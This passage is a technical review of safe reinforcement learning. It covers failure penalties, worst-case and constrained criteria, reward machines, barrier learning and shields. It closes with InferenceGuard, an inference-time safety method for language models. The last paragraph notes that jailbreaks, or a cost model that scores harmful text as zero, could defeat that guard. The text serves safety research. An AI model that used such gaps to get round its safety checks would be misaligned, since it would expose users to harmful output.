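*Safe Value Functions* states without proof that the result should carry over to systems with random disturbances if there is a robust safe set, meaning a set of states in which some policy can keep the system regardless of the disturbances.

A short argument confirms this for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. Some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state always maximises reward, and there are only finitely many such policies. Each one that can fail has a positive probability of failing, so a large enough penalty makes it worse than a safe policy. But the threshold now depends on that probability as well as on how long failure takes, as in the bound $4/q - 5$. A designer can work out the penalty for a deterministic system from the rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure, but also needs to know the probability of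 failure when the system is random.

The paper also predicts that penalties will do harm if the robust safe set is empty. Suppose that $a$ earns +1 and fails once in 1,000 uses, while $b$ earns +5 and fails once in 100. The designer accepts a failure risk of 1 in 100 per step, so $b$ is the better choice. If the penalty for each failure exceeds 439, however, the agent chooses $a$ and gives up about four fifths of its reward. Ameloot's criterion cannot rank the two actions, because both keep failing forever.

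When a designer tolerates some risk, there may be no penalty that produces the right behaviour. In an example from the paper, a controller leaves a safe state with probability $\theta$. Leaving earns a reward of 1 but ends in failure. If this is treated as a single choice with a discount factor of 0.1, the expected reward and the discounted risk are both $0.1\,\theta$. If the designer accepts a discounted risk of up to 0.01, the best permitted choice is $\theta = 0.1$.

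With a penalty $p$, the agent instead maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

If the penalty $p$ is below 10, the agent always leaves, and if $p$ is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every $\theta$ is equally good, including $\theta = 1$, which always ends in failure. So no penalty makes the right $\theta$ the only optimal one. Penalties work when the permitted risk is zero because the agent can then stay inside the safe set and maximise reward there. In this respect, Ameloot's strict standard is easier to combine with reward than a lenient one, which needs explicit limits on expected cost.

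### Remembering the worst outcome

Ameloot also considered estimates that can move in only one direction, so that the agent cannot keep changing its mind. If the agent remembers the best reward that each action has earned, it remembers +5 for $b$ and prefers $b$ forever. Remembering the worst result does work. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, had built an algorithm on this idea, as a counterpart to Q-learning for agents that minimise their worst possible total cost instead of their expected cost. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes the update in terms of rewards:

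$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\right\}$$

The estimate changes only when an outcome is worse than anything the agent expected, so the algorithm, like A-learning, needs no step size. The estimates have to start high, because an estimate that starts too low can never rise.

In Ameloot's task, with a discount factor of 0.5, both estimates can start at 10, the value of receiving +5 forever. The estimate for $b$ stays at 10 as long as $b$ yields +5. The first failure lowers it to $-10 + 0.5 \times 10 = -5$. The estimate for $a$ never falls below 2, so from then on the agent takes $a$. The same happens if $b$ fails at random, whether once in ten uses or once in a million, and nobody has to calculate a penalty. As with A-learning, the agent fails exactly once, but that failure may take a very long time to happen.

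Like Ameloot's criterion, Heger's depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. But it uses numbers, as reward maximisation does, so it can rank policies that all fail. For example, if the penalty for a crash equals the car's speed on impact, a car that can't avoid a wall should brake.

Numerical penalties also allow trade-offs that Ameloot rules out. Suppose that careful driving incurs a penalty of 3 per step for fuel and time, which totals 30 with a discount factor of 0.9, and that a crash incurs a single penalty of 10 and ends the run. Crashing immediately then gives the smaller worst-case total. If only failures are penalised, the two criteria agree from a safe start, because a worst-case total of zero means that no possible outcome is a failure.

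Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, object that worst-case criteria are "typically too restrictive". The same objection applies to Ameloot's criterion, which keeps the car parked on the icy road, where the brakes sometimes fail. If action $b$ fails once in a million uses, an agent that sticks to $a$ gives up about 4 million units of reward for every failure it avoids. The criterion is too strict if a failure dents a bumper, but perhaps not if it kills someone.

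Mihatsch and Neuneier's alternative transforms the difference between the observed and expected outcomes before Q-learning uses it to correct an estimate. One such transformation multiplies the difference by $1-\kappa$ when the outcome is better than expected and by $1+\kappa$ when it is worse, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0$, the agent maximises ordinary expected reward, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1, its objective approaches the worst-case criterion.

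In the variant of Ameloot's task, an agent with $\kappa = 0.9$ refuses $b$ if it fails once in ten uses but accepts it if it fails once in 1,000. Many designers would want this, but an agent that accepts $b$ keeps failing forever, though rarely, so it doesn't meet Ameloot's criterion. Malfaz and Salichs make a similar compromise by adding to Q-learning a fear-inspired mechanism that takes the worst results into account, and a "daring factor" that sets how much those results count.

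Worst-case estimates, like ordinary ones, may no longer converge to the correct values if a neural network stores them. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) took an earlier analysis of how much an agent loses by acting on approximate values and extended it to worst-case problems.

### Turning "eventually never again" into reward

An agent that loses 1 for each failure, and has no other reward, agrees with Ameloot's criterion as long as it can avoid failing altogether. If it has to fail at least once, the two can disagree. Suppose that it can either fail now and never again, or fail at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option costs 1 and the second costs

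$$0.9^{10} + 0.9^{20} + 0.9^{30} + \dots \approx 0.54$$

So the agent chooses to fail forever. A discount factor above 0.933 would reverse the choice. If the failures came every 100 steps instead, the discount factor would have to be above 0.993.

Choosing different rewards can't remove this problem in general. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no translation of "reach the goal" or "never fail" into discounted reward preserves optimality, even if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that earns the most reward also has the highest possible probability of meeting the objective. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because a learning agent doesn't know them.

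The proof compares two actions, one that is quick but not certain to reach the goal and one that is slow but certain to. Suppose that the quick action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise never, while the certain one takes 1,000 steps on average. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the quick action is worth 0.99 and the certain one only about 0.09. Whatever the rewards and the discount factor, the certain action can be made slow enough to be worth less than the quick one. The same construction covers "eventually always" if the agent stays at the goal once it gets there, since reaching the goal then means staying there forever.

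Average reward avoids the impatience of discounting. The obvious choice is to pay 1 for every step without a failure and 0 for every failure. An agent that eventually stops failing then has an average of 1. But this reward can rank imperfect policies wrongly. Suppose that the agent has two options:

| Option | Chance of eventually never failing again | Expected average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of never failing, otherwise failure at every step | 90% | 0.90 |
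| a failure every 20 steps, forever | 0% | 0.95 |

The agent picks the second option. A penalty for each failure only strengthens this preference, because the first option has twice as many failures per step on average.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the past. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state as the agent acts and determines the reward from its current state. For "never fail", Alur and colleagues' machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first failure and 0 afterwards. The long-run average reward is 1 for a run without failures and 0 for any other, so its expected value equals the probability of never failing.

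The objective "eventually never fail again" is harder because the machine must allow any finite number of failures. Alur and colleagues prove that for the opposite kind of objective, making something happen infinitely often, no machine works in every environment if it observes only whether that thing happens. They leave open whether a machine that also observes states and actions could do better.

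*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that such machines exist for a large class of objectives, which includes "eventually never fail again". The machine records every transition that the agent has experienced. It uses this record to find groups of states where the agent could stay forever without failing, and designates one action for each state in such a group. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it is in a group and keeps to the designated actions. If it deviates, the reward stops until the agent experiences a transition that is new to the machine. There are only finitely many transitions, so the reward can resume only finitely often. An agent that keeps failing every 20 steps therefore ends up with an average reward of 0.

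The memory the machine needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper also proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, the discount factor is $1 - 1/k$, the permitted error is $1/k$, and the permitted probability of exceeding that error is $1/k^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds exceed their permitted error, and from some round on every policy the agent learns is optimal. As with A-learning's fixpoint, nobody can tell which round that is.

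*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller machine but makes a stronger assumption, that the agent can reach every state from every other state. The agent can then recover from any mistake without a restart. For "eventually never fail again", the machine has two modes. The first gives no reward. The agent can switch at any time to the second, which gives a reward of 1 per step but allows no failures. If the agent fails there, it has to reset the machine, with a penalty, before it can receive any reward again.

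If the penalty for a reset is large enough, then among policies that act only on the current state of the environment and the machine, those with the highest average reward also have the best chance of eventually never failing again. A penalty above $1/p_{\min}$ is sufficient, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on how often such a policy resets the machine if it keeps resetting it forever. To set the penalty this way, the designer again has to know how infrequent these resets can be.

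This machine can fail when policies have unlimited memory. Kazemi and colleagues describe a policy that goes one step without a failure and then resets, goes two steps and resets, then three, and so on. The resets become so rare that they don't affect the average reward, so the policy earns as much as one that never resets, even though it violates the objective. The larger machine from 2024 avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every policy.

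Kazemi and colleagues can also add a second reward, which the agent maximises only among the policies that best meet the objective. This keeps the strict priority of Ameloot's standard and gives the agent a further goal.

All these translations assume finitely many states, fixed probabilities and an agent that sees the full state. They don't cover Ameloot's alternating action unless the agent can observe how many times it has used $b$. A-learning's guarantee needs none of these assumptions but covers only tasks with a strategy, whereas the translations are meant to maximise the probability of success even when success cannot be guaranteed.

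### When the agent would rather stop

An agent that receives only penalties may do best by ending the run. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but cannot itself be computed. In AIXI's mathematics, the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, in which every reward is 0.

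The sign of the rewards then determines how the agent treats death. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's best policy unchanged, but here it can reverse that policy because the reward for being dead stays at 0.

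An agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, gets a discounted total of −10 if it continues forever and 0 if it stops. To make stopping worse than continuing, the designer has to penalise stopping by more than 10, or by more than 100 if the discount factor is 0.99.

The same effect appears in the threshold formula from *Safe Value Functions* through the term $V_{\min}$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and failure within 10 steps, the sufficient penalty is about 13 for rewards between 0 and 1. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward before the failure, so that they lie between −1 and 0, the sufficient penalty rises to about 112, because failing now also ends the negative rewards.

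Martin and colleagues also find that as AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of the probability that it will die at the next step on the path it is actually following tends to zero, whatever the true probability is. This is because everything it observes while alive is consistent with living forever. It may still expect to die if it acted differently.

The problem is milder for an agent whose only signals are failures. If each failure counts as −1 and every other step as 0, continuing without failures is worth the same as ending the run. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either if it can avoid failure, but is better off if the run ends when it can't. Ameloot's criterion leads to a similar result, as in the example of the wrecked car that produces no further signals.

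A-learning doesn't add up losses, so the agent has no incentive to end the run, although on a hard task ending it may be the only option left. A designer can forbid ending the run with an aversive signal, without deciding how many units of reward the agent's continued operation is worth.

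## Comparison with constrained and safe reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning treats failure separately from reward, instead of putting both on the same scale as a penalty does. The agent maximises reward only among the policies whose failures stay within a limit. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal and a limit on cost to the ordinary Markov decision process. How often the agent may still fail depends on which quantity the designer limits.

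### Three kinds of limit

Let $D_t$ be 1 if the agent fails at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The designer can require a policy $\pi$ to meet any of these conditions:

- an expected-cost limit, $E_\pi\left[\sum_t D_t\right] \le d$;
- a risk limit, $P_\pi(D_t = 1 \text{ for some } t) \le \omega$;
- a zero-failure limit, $P_\pi(D_t = 0 \text{ for all } t) = 1$.

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten trips per run. On each trip it can take the main road, which earns a reward of 1 and never causes a failure, or a shortcut, which earns 3 but produces an aversive signal one time in ten. A failure doesn't end the run or reduce the reward. The designer sets both $d$ and $\omega$ to 0.1.

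Under the expected-cost limit, the robot can take one shortcut per run. Under the risk limit, it does best to take the shortcut on the first trip. If that trip fails, the run already counts as a failed one and further failures make no difference, so the robot takes the shortcut on the other nine trips as well. Under the zero-failure limit, it always takes the main road. On average, 1,000 runs turn out as follows:

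| Limit | Runs with a failure | Failures | Reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 651 | 1,000 | 30 |
| expected cost at most 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| risk at most 0.1 | 100 | 190 | 13.8 |
| zero failures | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The expected-cost limit also does not restrict how failures are distributed across runs. A robot that takes ten shortcuts in every tenth run and none in the others earns the same reward and still has 100 failures, but they occur in only about 65 runs.

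Every run that fails contains at least one failure, so the probability of failing is at most the expected number of failures. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) notes that researchers use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability of failure, which is hard to handle directly, with a stricter limit on expected cost. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows that the two quantities are equal if the first failure ends the run. If the designer sets $d$ or $\omega$ to zero, all three conditions are the same.

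The expected-cost and risk limits apply to each run separately, so every further 1,000 runs may bring another 100 or 190 failures. Ameloot's criterion applies to the agent's whole life. If the robot observes the same features on every trip, A-learning deletes the shortcut after its first failure, so the robot fails only once. A limit on discounted cost can similarly allow failures to continue forever within a single endless run. An agent that fails once in 1,000 steps forever has an expected discounted cost of only 0.1 if the discount factor is 0.99.

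### Meeting a limit on expected cost

Many algorithms for expected-cost limits are Lagrangian methods, which turn the limit back into a penalty $\lambda$. During learning, they raise $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below.

In the delivery task, a shortcut is worth $3 - 0.1\lambda$ and the main road is worth 1, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 20$. Below 20 the robot takes every shortcut, and above 20 it takes none. It can take the permitted one shortcut in ten only on average, as $\lambda$ moves above and below 20, or by choosing at random when $\lambda$ is exactly 20. A fixed penalty therefore has difficulty producing a tolerated level of risk, while adjusting the penalty makes the agent repeatedly cross the limit on its way to the right average. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*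 that such methods typically guarantee the limit only in the long run, after a possibly unbounded number of violations.

Wachi and colleagues' survey lists 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment under an expected-cost limit. Twelve have no theoretical guarantee of safety, five are guaranteed to be safe only after learning has converged, and just one is also guaranteed to be safe during training.

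### Limiting the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, chose a risk limit. They consider processes with error states, such as a chemical plant whose pressure has risen so high that it may explode. Entering an error state ends the run. The risk of a policy from state $x$ is the probability of ever entering one:

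$$\rho^\pi(x) = P(x_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid x_0 = x)$$

$\Phi$ is the set of error states. The agent maximises reward among the policies whose risk is at most $\omega$ from every state of interest.

Geibel and Wysotzki had two objections to penalties. A large penalty will generally make the agent avoid error states, but the designer does not learn how large the remaining risk is. They also thought it inappropriate to add the plant's yield and the cost of an explosion together when lives are at stake. Ameloot would presumably have agreed with the second objection. But they also held that avoiding error states completely is generally impossible, and that a designer should therefore be able to choose the risk. In one of their tasks, a grid on which the agent's moves sometimes go astray, every policy has the same worst possible outcome, so neither a worst-case criterion nor the failure-avoidance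 criterion can be used to choose between policies.

Because each run contains at most one failure, the risk equals an undiscounted expected cost, with a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else. The agent can therefore learn it as it learns values in Q-learning. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm scores each action by multiplying its value by $\xi$ and subtracting its risk. It raises $\xi$, which gives reward more weight, until the risk of some state exceeds $\omega$. They applied it to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The outflow had to stay close to a set value, while the level and concentrations in the tank had to stay within fixed bounds, apart from a permitted chance of leaving them. The algorithm is a heuristic, with no proof that it finds the best policy within the risk limit.

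### Where Ameloot's criterion belongs

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field's methods into two groups. The first group changes the optimality criterion, for instance to the worst possible return, a weighted sum of return and risk, or return subject to constraints. The second keeps the usual criterion and changes how the agent explores. Some methods in this group give the agent outside knowledge, such as a starting policy, demonstrations or a teacher to ask. For example, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-flying competition began its search with neural networks copied from teachers that flew without errors. Other methods in the group measure risk and use it to decide what the agent tries.

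Ameloot relates his work to the first part, and his criterion is closest to the worst-case group, where García and Fernández also put Heger. But it fits their definition of safe reinforcement learning badly, because they define the field as learning to maximise expected return where safety also matters. Ameloot's agent has no return to maximise, since he replaces the usual criterion instead of modifying it as the others do.

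A-learning also changes exploration, since the agent never tries a deleted action again. García and Fernández expected such overlaps, because an agent with a new criterion will also explore differently. But A-learning uses none of the outside knowledge that methods in the second part of the field rely on, so it has to learn about each danger by encountering it.

The survey also reports a weakness of worst-case methods. In 2003, Gaskett found Heger's algorithm extremely pessimistic on a cliff where movement was partly random. A-learning would similarly delete actions on a narrow path where any step may slip over the edge, until the path was blocked, however rare the slips were.

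### Safety first, reward second

Ameloot suggests, for new features, that reward should be only a "softer ranking mechanism" for the actions still allowed. This also suits an agent whose features never change. Suppose the delivery robot also had a third road that never fails and earns a reward of 2. The robot would permanently delete the shortcut after one failure, however high the shortcut's reward, and then learn to prefer the third road to the main one.

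Ameloot did not work this out, but his theorem covers every run of A-learning, whatever rule the agent uses to choose among the remaining actions. The agent can therefore choose by reward without weakening the guarantee, though this may change when the failures happen. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest reward may leave a dangerous alternative untested for a long time, and then fail when it finally tries it.

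Castellano and colleagues reached the same order of priorities independently and gave it a mathematical form. Their agent receives a reward $R_t$ and a damage signal $D_t$, which is 0 or 1. It maximises

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma^t R_{t+1} + \log(1 - D_{t+1})\right)\right]$$

The logarithm is 0 when nothing goes wrong, because $\log 1 = 0$, and minus infinity when damage occurs. A policy with any chance of causing damage, however small, therefore has an expected value of minus infinity, so there is no need to find a large enough penalty.

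Rewards are bounded and discounted, so their sum is finite and the total splits into two parts:

$$\text{value of a policy} = \text{expected discounted reward} + \text{barrier}$$

The barrier is 0 if the policy never causes damage and minus infinity otherwise. The optimal barrier $B^*(s,a)$ is 0 if the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still avoid damage forever with probability one. It defines the boundary of the safe set and does not depend on rewards, so an agent can learn it before anyone chooses its task.

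The agent can also learn both parts together. It starts with $B = 0$ everywhere and makes three updates after each step:

1. $B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-D) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$
2. $Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$
3. $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + B(s,a)$

The first update is the Barrier Learner's rule, in which minus infinity marks a pair as permanently ruled out. The second is ordinary Q-learning with step size $\eta$, and the third copies the prohibition into the value estimate. The agent chooses only among actions whose barrier is still 0. Castellano and colleagues prove that if the agent can test any remaining pair on demand and the step sizes shrink suitably, the estimates converge with probability one to the best values a safe policy can achieve.

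Ameloot's objection to shrinking step sizes is weaker here, because smaller steps slow down only the learning about reward. A newly discovered danger still affects the agent's behavior immediately.

### A robot that learns where the walls are

Castellano and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot in a 5 × 5 metre room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second and chooses a new heading every half second. Because it turns gradually, it can get too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. Rounding its position, heading and action to a 21 × 21 × 8 × 8 grid gives 28,224 state-action pairs. Touching a wall or the obstacle counts as damage.

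The robot first learned only the barrier. Each episode began in a random state and ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. The robot chose at random among the actions it had not yet ruled out. This phase lasted two million episodes.

The robot then had to travel from one corner of the room to a circle near another. At each step it received a penalty equal to its distance from the goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, and a collision brought a penalty of 100. One agent used the learned barrier, while an ordinary Q-learning agent had only the rewards and penalties. Both took a random action one time in ten, but the agent with the barrier chose from the permitted actions. At several points in training, the experimenters ran 100 trajectories without random actions. The agent with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 every time. The ordinary agent reached it in only 49, both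 after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000.

When both agents succeeded, the one with the barrier was usually faster, although it left a wider gap around the obstacle. The grid probably accounts for part of the extra distance, because each cell contains many exact positions and a collision from any one of them rules out the action for the whole cell.

The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the barrier. The ordinary agent had no practice before its 50,000 episodes, while the agent with the barrier had already had two million, so the experiment doesn't show that learning the barrier first takes less experience overall. Learning it first is worthwhile if the robot will have many tasks in the same room, because it needs to learn to avoid the walls only once.

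The robot also had to hit walls to learn the barrier. Each collision rules out a state-action pair that was still allowed, so there can be at most 28,224 collisions if the robot never acts in a state where every action is ruled out. That is few for two million episodes, but far too many for most real robots. Castellano and colleagues say that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model. In practice, someone would have to learn the barrier in a simulator and hope that the simulator is accurate near the walls.

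### A budget of failures

Some failures are tolerable if they are few. Castellano and colleagues therefore also consider requiring that damage occur at most $M$ times in a run, with probability one. The agent can't meet this requirement well by looking only at the current state.

In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, the agent goes left or right at each step. Going left earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a damage budget of 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. A memoryless policy can't do this, because the state is the same at every step. The only memoryless policy that is sure to stay within the budget goes right immediately and earns nothing.

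The remedy is to add the remaining budget $K$ to the state. It starts at $M$ and falls by one with each unit of damage:

$$K_0 = M, \qquad K_{t+1} = K_t - D_{t+1}$$

A new damage signal occurs only when $K$ would fall below zero. The agent must never receive this signal in the enlarged task, so "at most $M$ failures" becomes "no failures" and the barrier method applies unchanged. The same technique turned a missed deadline into an aversive signal on Ameloot's grid, where the state included a clock.

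The enlarged task has $M+1$ copies of every state, but the agent doesn't need a separate table for each. A pair that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one, so it is enough to store the smallest sufficient budget $k_*(s,a)$. It satisfies

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\left[\,d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that can follow, and $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if that step can cause damage and 0 otherwise. A computer can start with zeros and apply the formula repeatedly. It has to start there because adding 1 to every value of a solution gives another solution, which would demand more caution than necessary. As in Ameloot's tasks, only which outcomes are possible matters, and their exact probabilities don't.

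For the car that comes to rest at the wall after a crash, the smallest sufficient budget is 0 in the 45 safe states and 1 in the 10 lost states. If someone put the car back in (5, 4) after every crash, the smallest sufficient budget there would be infinite.

An expected-cost limit of the same size restricts only the average damage, so individual runs can exceed it. In the left-right example, an agent with a limit of 5 expected units of damage goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average reward is also 5, but the damage varies widely. One run in six has no damage, one in three has more than 5 units, and about one in 38 has 20 or more.

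A budget that holds with certainty can still permit many failures, because an agent that maximises reward will risk the failures the budget allows to earn more. If the delivery robot may fail once per run, it earns the most reward by taking the shortcut until it fails and the main road after that. It then fails in 651 of 1,000 runs, far more than under the expected-cost limit of 0.1.

Ameloot's criterion allows any finite number of failures, with no preset maximum. For example, an agent that either fails or reaches safety at each step, with equal probability, until it reaches safety will eventually stop failing with probability one, but no fixed failure budget is certain to be enough for it. A fixed budget has the practical advantage that a violation can be detected as soon as the agent exceeds it.

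### Filters that block actions in advance

Budgets and barriers limit failures but don't prevent the first one. A safety filter, or shield, can prevent it if it has a correct model. Such a filter can compute the car's 45 safe states before the car moves, so a car that uses it and starts in one of those states never crashes. An A-learning agent has to find the same limits by crashing. Of the car's 165 state-action pairs, 30 lead straight into the wall, and if every state is used as a start state, a run that explores enough will include each of these crashes exactly once.

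The filter needs a definition of failure before any failure has happened, and information about which states an action can lead to. A failure signal supplies neither, because it arrives after the action and indicates only that this action was a mistake in this state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* names the need for an approximate model as the main disadvantage of its method, and argues that it is unavoidable. If the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, the filter needs information about which actions are dangerous in which states.

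The model can be much simpler than the environment, because it only has to cover what matters for safety. The filter works with any learning algorithm, since it uses only the agent's observations and actions. In most of the paper's experiments, the filter also made learning more effective.

However, a filter can fail if its model is wrong. If the model assumes that the brakes always work, the filter will let the car drive at speeds that are unsafe on ice, and a fixed filter will continue to allow those speeds after every crash. A-learning would delete the action after the first crash. The two methods could be combined, with a filter to prevent the failures that the designer can foresee and deletions to deal with the rest.

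Wachi and colleagues' table shows the benefit of methods designed for safe exploration. Of the ten algorithms it lists for limits that must hold at every step with probability one, nine are guaranteed to be safe during training too. Much work of this kind relies on known dynamics or on a mathematical certificate of safety supplied in advance. The two listed algorithms that limit the total cost of a run with probability one are guaranteed to be safe only after learning has converged.

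*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) points out that Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy if a permanent block keeps the agent from trying some actions. The paper instead proposes a supervisor that decides which actions to block based on the actions that led to the current state. For example, a robot with a faulty motor may not turn right twice in a row. It can still try a right turn in every state, as long as it sometimes arrives there by another move. But if the rule permits a right turn only after two moves up, a robot that starts at the bottom of a 4 × 4 grid can never turn right in the lowest two rows.

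Chen gives an exact condition for when a rule leaves the best policy available, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment. Unlike Ameloot, Chen aims to permanently remove any action that is dangerous in a state regardless of how the agent got there, even if the most rewarding policy uses that action.

### Violations that end on a known date

Recent work tries to confine all violations to an initial phase. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with an estimation phase of $t_s$ episodes, during which the agent's policies may break the limits. After that, the agent uses only policies from a set that meets them. If no episode's violation can exceed $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total over $T$ episodes satisfies

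$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{Violation}(\pi^t) \le C\,t_s$$

The bound doesn't depend on $T$, so running more episodes doesn't increase it. The algorithm's final output is an average of its safe policies. This average also meets the limits because the safe set is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members.

A-learning's bound on mistakes is also independent of how long the agent runs, but its last mistake may come at any time. Here the violations end after episode $t_s$. In exchange, the guarantee has a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, and it concerns the policy's value on each constraint. If the constraint is an expected-cost limit of 0.1, a delivery robot that takes one shortcut per run has zero violation, yet fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. A positive limit also makes it easier to know when to stop estimating, because within an episode of fixed length, a danger too rare to appear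 in the data adds little to the expected cost, but it would break a zero-failure limit.

### Almost-sure limits for language models

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a failure budget to text. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A separate cost model scores how harmful the response is becoming, and the total discounted cost must stay within a budget $d$ with probability one.

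As in the work on damage budgets, the remaining budget $z$ becomes part of the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the current token. Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma$ takes account of the fact that later costs count for less. When the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one.

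Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several continuations, keeps the most promising and extends them until the response is complete. A small network predicts whether the budget will last to the end and how helpful the response will be. If the network predicts the budget will run out, InferenceGuard gives the continuation a large finite penalty, since a computer can't usefully work with an infinite one.

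Looking ahead is essential. Ji and colleagues also tried adding the budget to two methods that choose one token at a time. It didn't help, because the budget didn't affect either method until it had run out, and by then it was too late to recover. The car that avoids only immediate crashes has the same problem.

When none of the continuations is safe, InferenceGuard generates new ones and prevents the model from reusing a token from a failed attempt in the same position. This resembles A-learning's deletions, except that the prohibition is temporary. The prohibition can also exclude harmless tokens, because InferenceGuard does not identify which tokens made the attempt fail.

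The test used prompts from a public safety dataset with 3,400 test examples and a budget of 10. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and all of them with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The rival methods used an adjustable, Lagrangian-style penalty. Some had reasonable average costs, but all produced responses that exceeded the budget, and they were needlessly cautious when a response was already safe. Versions of two rivals that tracked the budget came closest to InferenceGuard, which suggests that tracking the budget accounts for much of the improvement.

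The theorem describes the best possible policy, but the actual system examines a limited number of continuations and relies on a network that can be wrong. Its 9% failure rate with Alpaca-7B therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. The perfect score with Beaver-7B-v3 also doesn't establish a success probability of one. Even 3,400 successes in a row would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,100, with 95% confidence.

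Ji and colleagues left open whether their guarantee holds against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The cost model is another weak point because it plays the same role as the car's crash sensor. If it assigns a harmful response a cost of zero, the budget doesn't change and the response counts as safe.
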